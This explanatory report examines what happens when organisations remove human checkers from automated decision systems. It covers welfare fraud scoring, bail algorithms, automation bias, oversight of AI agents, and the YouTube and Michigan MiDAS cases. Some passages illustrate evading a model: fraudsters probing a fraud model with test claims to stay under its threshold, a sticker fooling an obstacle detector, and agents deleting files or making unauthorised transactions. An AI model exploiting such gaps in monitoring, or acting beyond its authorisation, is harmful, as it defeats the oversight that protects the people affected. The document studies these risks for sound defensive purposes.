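# Vulnerabilities of Predictive Models in Automated Systems Without Human Checks

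## Predictive models inside automated systems

A predictive model is a program, fitted to data, that turns an input into a score, a label, a forecast or a piece of text. Banks use these models to spot stolen cards, websites use them to find prohibited posts, and governments use them to pick out doubtful benefit claims. The model is one part of a pipeline, the chain of data sources, models, rules and actions that a case passes through. Many pipelines also include a human checker, who sees a model's output before it takes effect and can change it.

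Organisations have begun to remove the person who checks a model's outputs. A wrong output can then stop a payment or delete a post before anyone has looked at it. An outsider who learns how to fool the model has no human reviewer to get past, and a fault may go unnoticed for months. There is also a serious case for removing human checkers, because they often fail and models are sometimes more accurate.

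### From input to action

When someone claims a welfare benefit, for example, the agency's software combines the claimant's form with data the agency already holds, such as past claims and bank details. From this input data, the software computes features, the measurable quantities the model uses, such as the age of the bank account in days or the number of other claims from the same address. The model combines the features into a score, here an estimated probability of fraud between 0 and 1. It learned how to combine them from old claims with labels, meaning the correct answers that an investigation or appeal later established.

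The score alone does not affect the claimant. The system compares it with a threshold and flags the claim if the score is, say, 0.7 or above. A rule sets what happens to a flagged claim, such as "hold the payment" or "send to a caseworker". The payment system carries out that action, and a database records the case, which engineers may use to train the next version of the model. People choose the threshold and the rule, and they can change either one without changing the model.

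*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution because each can fail differently. A prediction may be inaccurate, while an execution may be unauthorized or irreversible. In practice, these stages can merge. If a lender always follows a credit score, the score determines the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has held that producing such a score can count as an automated decision, as Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*.

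Designers cannot count on the score being right. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning engineering, recommends treating a model as an unreliable component that will sometimes fail for reasons nobody foresaw. The same input usually produces the same mistake, and the mistakes may fall mostly on one kind of person, whereas steel axles fail roughly at random.

### Thresholds and false flags

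A hypothetical agency receives 1,000,000 benefit claims a year, of which 1%, or 10,000, are fraudulent. Its model flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones. It therefore correctly flags 9,000 fraudulent claims and misses 1,000, but it also wrongly flags 19,800 of the 990,000 honest claims. Only about 31% of the 28,800 flags are correct.

The result surprises people because both error rates look small. Write *p* for the share of claims that are fraudulent, *s* for the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, and *f* for the share of honest claims that it flags. The share of flags that are right is then

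*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

which here comes to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or 0.3125. The rarity of fraud does most of the damage. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same model would be right in 83% of its flags. Overall accuracy is no guide either: this model classifies 97.9% of claims correctly, and a program that never flagged anyone would score 99%.

Moving the threshold does not solve the problem, because the scores of honest and fraudulent claims overlap. Some honest claimants have a new bank account and a crowded address, and some fraudsters look ordinary. A lower threshold catches more fraudsters but also more honest claimants. The middle row below shows the threshold the agency uses in this example, and the other two rows show plausible alternatives. All three rows are invented.

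| Threshold | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Missed frauds | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 70% | 0.5% | 3,000 | 4,950 | 59% |
| Base | 90% | 2% | 1,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| Lower | 95% | 5% | 500 | 49,500 | 16% |

Going from the base setting to the lower one catches 500 more frauds but also produces 29,700 more false flags, about 59 for each extra fraud. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether a flag leads to a phone call from a caseworker, which is a nuisance, or a stopped payment, which may mean missed rent.

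Real systems produce similar proportions. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) introduced an automated tool for housing benefit after a pilot in which 64% of the high-risk cases involved a wrong payment. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that, in use, the share was 37% in 2020–21, 34% the next year and 37% the year after. The match with 31% is loose, because the tool did not use machine learning and "wrong" covered innocent error as well as fraud. Council staff reviewed each flag, so a false one put an honest household through an investigation but did not automatically stop its benefit. A system can make financial sense to its owner even when it is wrong about most of the people it flags. In 2021–22, each pound spent on full case reviews returned £2.71.

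### Where people stand

People can oversee a pipeline like this one in three ways. An approver must sign off on each decision before it takes effect. A watcher follows cases as they are processed and steps in when something looks wrong. A reviewer looks at monthly counts or a periodic audit and adjusts the system afterwards.

Baum and Laux describe the approver as a "gate" and the watcher as a "switch". A widely used scale of automation puts only one step between a computer that acts if a human approves and one that allows a short time for a veto, but the human's role changes in kind. No claim moves when the approver is absent, but every claim does when the watcher is. A watcher also needs enough time to act before the output takes effect. A car's emergency braking leaves no such time, so the driver cannot check that decision.

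A person who reviews monthly totals can improve next month's decisions, but too late to help those harmed by this month's. At the hypothetical agency, this reviewer would see about 2,400 flags a month, and the total would be the same whether the people flagged were fraudsters or honest claimants. Darapaneni and colleagues identify late detection of individual harm as the weakness of this position and recommend combining all three positions according to the stakes.

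### How the check disappears

Some organisations plan to remove human checks. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human approval as the current default, and many expected people to move from approving to watching. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to build confidence in a system first and then "incrementally release the human".

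Elsewhere, job cuts have reduced human checking. The Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) concerns New Zealand's welfare ministry, which has lost hundreds of workers while expanding automated decision-making. The association is a trade union with an interest in protecting jobs, and the wrongly suspended payments in its complaint followed a rushed law change that staff processed by hand. Its evidence supports the claim that the ministry has less capacity to check decisions, but does not yet show that automation has made the errors worse.

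A rise in the number of flags can have the same effect even if no staff are laid off. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to examine a flag, the invented agency's 28,800 flags take 9,600 hours a year, roughly the work of six people. If managers lower the threshold as in the table, the number of flags rises to 59,000, and the same six people have less than ten minutes for each.

A human check may also remain in place after it has become a formality. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it acts, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The figure does not prove carelessness, since most requests probably concern harmless commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, but it is what one would expect from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even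 when other evidence contradicts it. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated permission checks the default on most of its plans. It reported that they matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, though it was evaluating its own product. If users were already approving requests out of habit, manual review was also a weak standard for comparison.

The last route is the least visible because a model takes over a task that few people thought of as checking. DWP lends new claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, an advance on their first payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, claimants once had to attend a face-to-face appointment where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. A model now estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent, and an employee decides the high-risk ones. DWP calls this human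 decision the ultimate safeguard and maintains that the model makes no automated decisions.

That is true only of the flagged requests. The department's fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports a median payment delay of zero days for requests that no fraud control had picked out, and the department elsewhere refers to requests "approved automatically". The check once covered everyone, but it now covers only the claimants whom the model and a few other controls select, plus a random sample of low-risk cases. As a result, a fraudster whom the model misses usually gets no human review, although an honest claimant whom it flags still does.

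### Why organisations remove it

Cost is the obvious reason. At 20 minutes a claim, checking all 1,000,000 claims by hand would take the invented agency's staff about 333,000 hours. That is the work of more than 200 people, while six could check the flagged claims alone. American states have a stronger incentive. Under a new federal law, most states whose payment error rate in the food-aid programme SNAP is 6% or more will eventually have to fund part of the benefits themselves. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already bought AI tools to find problem cases. The national error rate in 2025 was 10.62%, which includes underpayments as well as overpayments and is largely made up of honest mistakes.

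The direct savings from a model can be modest. According to *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), DWP's model for advances led staff to reject about 7,000 requests over three years and directly saved less than £5 million. The department credited its wider controls with preventing much larger losses. It has not disclosed what the model cost.

Speed matters to claimants as well as managers, because most people who ask for an advance need money now, and same-day payment is better for them than waiting for an appointment. A model is also consistent, applying the same threshold on a Friday evening as on a Monday morning, although it will apply a bias just as consistently. Companies that moderate online content, such as Meta, have a further reason to replace human reviewers, because the work can mean looking at violence and abuse all day. Some decisions also come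 too fast or in too great a number for anyone to approve. In guidance reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, the EU's expert group on AI acknowledged in 2019 that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting of claims for a social relief grant unconstitutional and invalid, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government has appealed.

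### From scores to actions

Until recently, a checker usually had to judge a single score or label. Language models, which predict text, are harder to check because a long answer often has no single correct version to compare it with. By 2026 many organisations use them as agents, software in which a language model selects each step of a multi-step task. The model's text becomes an action when the surrounding program treats it as a command. If the model produces the name of a payment tool, an account and an amount, the program makes the payment, and there may be no threshold at any step in the process.

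Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents make the checker's task too hard for most people. The user has to follow an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. Possible errors include deleted files, leaked data and unauthorised transactions, and repeated requests for approval wear the user down. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose agent sends one human reviewer some 300 proposals a day to restructure loans and freeze accounts. Over an eight-hour day, that leaves 96 seconds for each proposal, without time to check anything else the agent does. They consider it inherently impossible for a person to approve every action of an agent that acts throughout a long task.

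### Manipulation and unnoticed failure

Without a human checker, a pipeline is vulnerable both to deliberate attacks and to the model's own consistent errors. *Planning for Mistakes* illustrates both with a driverless train that uses a camera and a model to detect obstacles with 99.99% accuracy. An attacker could stop the train from leaving by putting a sticker on the platform that the model always mistakes for an obstacle. Even without an attacker, the model may consistently fail to recognise people in wheelchairs, and these failures would barely lower its average accuracy.

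The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between malicious use and malfunctions, though by malicious use it mostly means people turning AI against others, not people deceiving a model that someone else runs. The distinction matters for defence because an attacker, unlike a malfunction, looks for ways around the safeguards engineers add. An average error rate measured on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle the cases an attacker chooses.

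At the invented agency, a fraud ring might manipulate the model by submitting small test claims until it learned which bank accounts and addresses keep the score below the threshold. The 90% detection rate would then hold only for everyone else's fraud. An unnoticed failure could start with a redesigned form that records a blank field as zero. The software would still process claims on time, but if the error doubled the share of honest claims that the model flags, from 2% to 4%, another 19,800 honest people a year would lose their payments.

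## What human checkers contribute and where they fail

A caseworker who reviewed the flags from that redesigned form would keep finding the same blank field and, after the tenth claim, would probably tell someone, even though testing the form was never part of the job. Human checkers do a lot of work that isn't in their job descriptions, so an organisation that removes them may lose more than it expects. But people are often poor at catching the model's mistakes, which is their main task, so the loss may also be smaller than expected.

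### The jobs of a checker

Suppose the invented agency's model flags a claim because eleven other claimants have the same address. The caseworker recognises the address as a hostel and releases the payment. The caseworker could correct this one error only by knowing something that was not in the data.

Checkers also notice patterns across cases, such as twelve claims in a week with the same oddly worded explanation. These might come from a fraud ring, or from a charity that helps people fill in the form. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes spotting manipulation and judging fairness among the tasks of human oversight. An experienced caseworker may informally help with both, even if only by reporting problems to the engineers.

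The caseworker's decisions also become labels for the next version of the model. Without them, the agency learns that a flag was false only if the claimant appeals or an investigator looks into the case. Some honest claimants will give up instead of appealing, and if the agency then records their claims as fraudulent, it will train the next model on incorrect labels.

Even the slowness of human review has some value, because a backlog can expose a fault. The agency's six reviewers handle about 115 flags a working day. If the faulty form raised the number of flags to 194 a day, they would fall behind and complain within a week or two, whereas a fully automated system would stop the extra payments without adding to anyone's workload.

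Finally, a checker answers for the decision, which can change what they decide. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied American bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. Presumably a judge who releases someone on official advice has less to fear if the release goes badly. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human sign-off also lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for a bad system to front-line staff who have little power over it.

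Accuracy comparisons measure only part of what human reviewers contribute. Researchers typically have people and a model judge cases with known answers, then count the mistakes. This measures the correction of single errors, but it measures the value of outside knowledge only if the people have information that the model lacks. It doesn't measure the reviewer's other contributions, which are noticing odd patterns, supplying labels, delaying decisions and answering for the result. A model can therefore make fewer mistakes in a fair comparison and still be a poor replacement for the reviewer. However, some of these other jobs don't require a person to review every case. For example, reviewers could also supply labels by judging a few hundred randomly chosen claims a month.

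### Errors that survive review

The correction of single errors can be put into a formula. Write *e* for the share of outputs that the model gets wrong, *m* for the chance that the checker misses such an error, and *a* for the errors that the checker adds by changing correct outputs, as a share of all outputs. The share of outputs that are still wrong after review is

*e* × *m* + *a*

At the invented agency, 19,800 of the 28,800 flags are false, so *e* among flagged claims is about 69%. Suppose reviewers clear 80% of the false flags but wrongly clear 5% of the true ones. They leave 3,960 false flags and 8,550 true ones, so 68% of the remaining flags are right, up from 31% before review. In the formula, *m* is 0.2 and *a* is 450 out of 28,800, or 1.6%, which gives a surviving error rate of about 15%.

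The table compares these reviewers with three alternatives. The hurried reviewers clear only 20% of false flags, as people might when they have a few minutes per case and tend to trust the model. The last row replaces the reviewer with a coin toss.

| Review | False flags left | True flags left | Share of remaining flags that are right | Errors among flagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19,800 | 9,000 | 31% | 19,800 |
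| Careful | 3,960 | 8,550 | 68% | 4,410 |
| Hurried | 15,840 | 8,550 | 35% | 16,290 |
| Coin toss | 9,900 | 4,500 | 31% | 14,400 |

The coin makes fewer errors than the hurried reviewers because most flags are false, so a flag cleared at random is usually a false one. But the coin also lets half of the detected fraudsters go. Counting a missed fraud and a wrongly stopped payment as equal errors can therefore make a useless reviewer look good, so an agency has to decide how much each kind of error matters before it can judge its staff.

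Review helps only if the checker removes more errors than they add, so *e* × (1 − *m*) must be greater than *a*. This condition is easy to meet among flagged claims but very hard to meet among the other 971,200, of which only 1,000 are fraudulent. If the careful reviewers examined all of those with the same skill, they would find 800 more frauds but wrongly stop 48,510 honest claims. As a model becomes more accurate, a checker must wrongly overrule it less often for review to reduce errors.

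The formula treats *m* as fixed, but in practice it varies from case to case. A crowded address that misleads the model may also make the caseworker reviewing the case suspicious, and the caseworker will then miss the model's error. The value of *m* also depends on how the reviewer works, how tired they are and whether they saw the model's answer first.

### Why people miss the model's mistakes

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits, where automatic controls ran the process and a human operator stood by to take over. Engineers had automated the work because they thought people unreliable, and then asked the same people to make sure that the automation was working. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," because an operator cannot check in real time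 a computer that weighs more factors, faster, than a person can.

Human checkers can sustain attention for only a limited time. Citing earlier vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The agency's caseworkers are better placed to stay attentive, because more than two-thirds of the flags they review are wrong. Someone watching the unflagged claims would find one fraud in about 971 claims.

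Human checkers also lose skills they don't use. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may have become a beginner again, yet has to take over when something has gone wrong and the work is hardest. Bainbridge worried that the operators of the time were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would never acquire. She proposed regular hands-on work or simulator practice. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training because they get the least practice on the job.

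Checkers may also look at a case and still accept the system's wrong answer, which is called automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments up to that time and found the bias in both experts and novices. Neither training nor instructions prevented it. A related fault, complacency, appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention, as they do in most offices.

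The effect can be very large. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with a suggested rating from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so *m* was about 0.8 for the first group and 0.55 for the second.

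The source of the advice may matter less than having it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

Other experiments have found much lower rates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with members of the public. Participants made their own identification before seeing a recommendation, and the researchers counted a switch to a wrong recommendation as automation bias. The rate was 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets. Committing to an answer first may have protected both groups, though the task also differed greatly from reading mammograms. The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice,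 which they were still reluctant to do. The experiment also did not test whether people miss a problem when the system fails to raise an alarm, and these errors matter most for the claims that a model does not flag.

Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. A claims system would probably have the same effect if approving a decision took one click and overruling it required a written justification, even if the designers added that requirement to encourage careful thought.

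### Do people add accuracy?

A checker can miss many errors and still be worth having, so the more useful evidence compares the person and the model together with each of them alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23.

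For checkers, the average matters less than whether the person or the AI is better at the task. When the people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design on different tasks, always with an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so involving them raised the error rate from the AI's 27% to 31%. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, so involving them lowered the error rate from 27% to 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

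These results have limits. The "better of the two" is known only after the experiment, whereas an organisation has to choose in advance. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, though most checkers do this kind of task. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022–23.

Newer evidence does not show the problem going away. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, they again found that combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone, by 0.53, but did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. Results varied widely between studies,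 and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this association may have had other causes.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) offers the best counter-evidence. It analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. Working with the weaker model, which scored 39% alone, raised their score by 16 percentage points, and working with the stronger one, GPT-4o, raised it by 24. They improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. People working with GPT-4o also scored higher than GPT-4o alone.

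Conversation seems to have made the difference. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and an explanation but could not ask it questions. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. A caseworker who receives a fraud score also cannot question the model. But the caseworker can telephone the claimant, which neither experiment allowed. When a claim has been wrongly flagged, that call may help more than any discussion with the model.

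Medical trials have had mixed results, partly because they test different things. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students using a language model diagnosed more accurately than the students or the model alone. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, physicians given the model's ordinary advice were 5 percentage points more accurate, a difference that could have been due to chance, and the format of the advice made a large difference. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model about as accurate as physicians helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased outputs greatly reduced the benefit.

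These trials mostly tested whether a model helps a doctor. The case for keeping a checker depends on whether the doctor's review improves the model's output. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* comes closer to testing this. General cardiologists reported that 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (statements without a basis in the patient's record), although they often described these as mild. Cardiologists overseeing the model caught most of them, and together they made fewer errors overall. The researchers did not directly test the model on its own, so the trial cannot show how many errors removing the cardiologist would add.

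### The case for removal

Bail decisions provide some of the strongest evidence for removing human checkers. In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new offence if released, and a judge may overrule its recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues showed in 2018 that such an algorithm can substantially outperform a judge working alone. Their study did not settle whether a judge who sees the algorithm's advice can improve on it.

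Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's, using records from a large mid-Atlantic city. Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use lenient judges' releases to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. From these differences between judges, they estimated the misconduct that would have followed if the algorithm had made the decisions. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge could not look better just by being stricter. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for example, the comparison was with releasing the 70% whom the algorithm rated safest.

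The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overruling it at random. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they could not justify these results by citing another aim. This makes the test fairer than one most officials could face.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight than the other judges to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The judges who beat the algorithm had similar experience and political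 affiliations to the others, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. A court could therefore identify them much more easily from their past decisions than from their CVs.

Green thinks the promise of human review creates a false sense of security, which allows governments to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. Most of the 41 policies in Green's survey were laws or bills, and they relied on people to correct algorithms without showing that people could. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's reasoning could make people trust it more even when it was wrong.

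However, Green does not recommend leaving the decision to the algorithm. Green argues that an agency should have to show that the algorithm is suitable and that any human review works, and that the public should be able to examine that evidence first. In one exception Green mentions, staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

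The case for removing human checkers is therefore strong where the model is rarely wrong and the checkers have only the same information as the model. It is weak for the claims the hypothetical agency's model flags, because most of those flags are false and a phone call can settle many of them. The agency would have little reason, though, to pay people to read the unflagged claims.

### Overseers of agents

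Agents may make Bainbridge's problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities needed to oversee them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). A person who delegates a task stops practising it, loses track of what is happening, and then relies on shortcuts instead of judgement. For example, experienced programmers who supervise coding agents may treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests.

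Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If a tired person approves a fluent, confident summary without checking it, the approval still counts as a success. Training on such approvals would favour outputs that are easy to skim and hard to question, which would further weaken the next round of oversight. Each link is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues argue from earlier research and do not measure the whole loop in a working system.

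Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that users will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that capabilities are improving too fast for people to catch up. Their evidence of mental decline is weaker, since it includes users' own accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which shows that people permanently lose the ability to oversee an agent.

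A more practical objection is that better explanations and activity logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that people rarely read such material closely and that explanations can bias the reader. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference, but their 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone.

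Others expect human oversight to become unnecessary as developers get better at aligning models, or making them act as people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that failures are unavoidable in systems that serve people with conflicting needs. They also point out that much alignment training uses ratings from people, who are subject to the same tiredness and liking for agreeable answers. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that alignment will make all checking unnecessary, but a weaker reason to keep a person as the checker, since another model might do that job.

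If overseeing an agent makes people worse at it, an organisation could respond by removing the overseers or by changing their job. Mitchell and colleagues want to change the job. They propose that overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's, regularly do the task without AI, take enforced breaks, and have no personal stake in approving the output. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance.

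One of their proposals is to plant known errors among the outputs and count how many an organisation's overseers catch, which would also show whether the repair had worked. If the invented agency planted 100 false flags in a month's queue and its caseworkers cleared only 30, it would know that *m* was about 0.7, not the 0.2 it had assumed.

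## What happened when human review was withdrawn

Planting errors can show how many mistakes a checker catches, but not what happens after an organisation removes its checkers. Four organisations have withdrawn much of their human review and left a public record of the results: YouTube in 2020, Michigan's unemployment agency from 2013 to 2015, Australia's welfare department from 2015 to 2019, and Meta in 2026. None ran a controlled experiment, and each changed other things at the same time. The systems in Michigan and Australia also used rules that people had written, rather than models fitted to data.

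### YouTube's wider net

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules and people to judge them. When the pandemic began in March 2020, the company sent many of its reviewers home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the resulting choice between two kinds of error. The company could have flagged only as many videos as the remaining reviewers could check, which would have left more harmful videos online. It chose instead to let the software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, which meant taking down some harmless ones.

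YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, a record for one quarter and, by its own account, more than double the previous total. The exact increase is uncertain because sources differ on the previous quarter's figure. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million, but Tubefilter (2020) gives 6.1 million, which would make the new total slightly less than double.

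The loss of human review explains only part of that rise. YouTube also deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Because both changes happened at the same time, the totals cannot show how much each contributed.

Appeals revealed the errors. They rose from 166,000 in the first quarter to 325,000 in the second. YouTube reinstated 25% of the appealed videos in the first quarter and 50%, or 161,000 videos, in the second. The company had expected this. It had warned video makers in March, assigned extra staff to appeals, and mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a channel) for videos that no person had reviewed. By September, after about six months, it was bringing reviewers back.

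### Why appeals do not give the error rate

These figures don't show what share of all the removals were mistakes. The 50% describes only the appealed videos, which were fewer than 3% of the total, and a spammer whose video YouTube rightly removed has little reason to appeal. Dividing 161,000 by 11.4 million gives 1.4%, but that would be the share of mistaken removals only if everyone who wrongly lost a video had appealed.

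If the staff who handle appeals always decide correctly, the share of all removals reversed on appeal equals *e* × *q*, where *e* is the share of removals that were wrong and *q* is the chance that the owner of a wrongly removed video appeals. In YouTube's figures, the reversed share is 1.4%, so *e* is 1.4% divided by *q*, but *q* is unknown.

| Share of wrongly treated owners who appeal | Implied share of removals that were wrong |
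|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 2% | 71% |

Appeals data cannot show which row is right, but there are reasons to think that *q* was low. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, 42% of the removed videos had no views and another 24% had ten or fewer, and many people would not appeal the removal of a video that nobody had watched. The decision to withhold strikes also gave video makers one less reason to appeal. If *q* fell for that reason, the error rate more than doubled, because successful appeals alone doubled, from about 0.7% of removals to 1.4%. Comparisons between quarters need some care, since Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that in June 2020 the company stopped counting appeals against other actions, such as age restrictions.

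YouTube said that in an ordinary quarter, reviewers look at millions of videos that the software has flagged and find nothing wrong with them. The software would probably not have removed all of those by itself, because YouTube could reserve automatic removal for the highest scores. Still, 161,000 reinstatements is far fewer than millions, and appeals probably reversed only a fraction of the mistakes that reviewers used to catch. YouTube could have measured the error rate by having people judge 1,000 removed videos chosen at random, which would usually give an estimate accurate to within about three percentage points.

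### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's evidence is better because the state eventually re-examined the cases that nobody had appealed. The 2008 recession had left its unemployment agency in poor shape. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* describes a $3.8 billion debt to the federal government and an audit finding that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. In October 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to handle claims and detect fraud. It laid off many of its staff, according to Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*.

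MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and used a set of if-then rules to turn the answers into a decision. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the overpayment, so a person charged with a $10,000 overpayment could owe $50,000 plus interest, including repayment of the original amount.

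Many of the accused had little chance of replying in time. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2018 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, gives the reasons five claimants listed in their complaint. The software searched claims from the previous six years and put questionnaires in online accounts that people no longer used. The questionnaire did not explain why the agency suspected the claimant, though it might ask whether they had intentionally provided false information. Later letters sometimes went to old addresses or were never posted, and the agency told people who found out after the 30-day limit that they could no longer appeal. The claimants also alleged that the agency left more than 90% of appeal-related phone calls unanswered.

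These were allegations, and the case later narrowed. In a 2023 ruling (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*), an appeal court noted that the agency had sent all four remaining claimants a questionnaire and notices months or years before it took any money. The court ruled for two agency supervisors without deciding whether those forms were lawful. But Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor also found that the agency had failed to notify accused people properly in 2014.

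### How often MiDAS was wrong

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the first result of the state's review, that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong in the 22,427 cases examined, all of which the computer had decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) then gave an interim result for cases with some staff involvement, and its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave final results for both groups.

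| How the agency reached the finding | Stage of the review | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | First, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone | Final, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | Interim, May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer, then an investigator | Final, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

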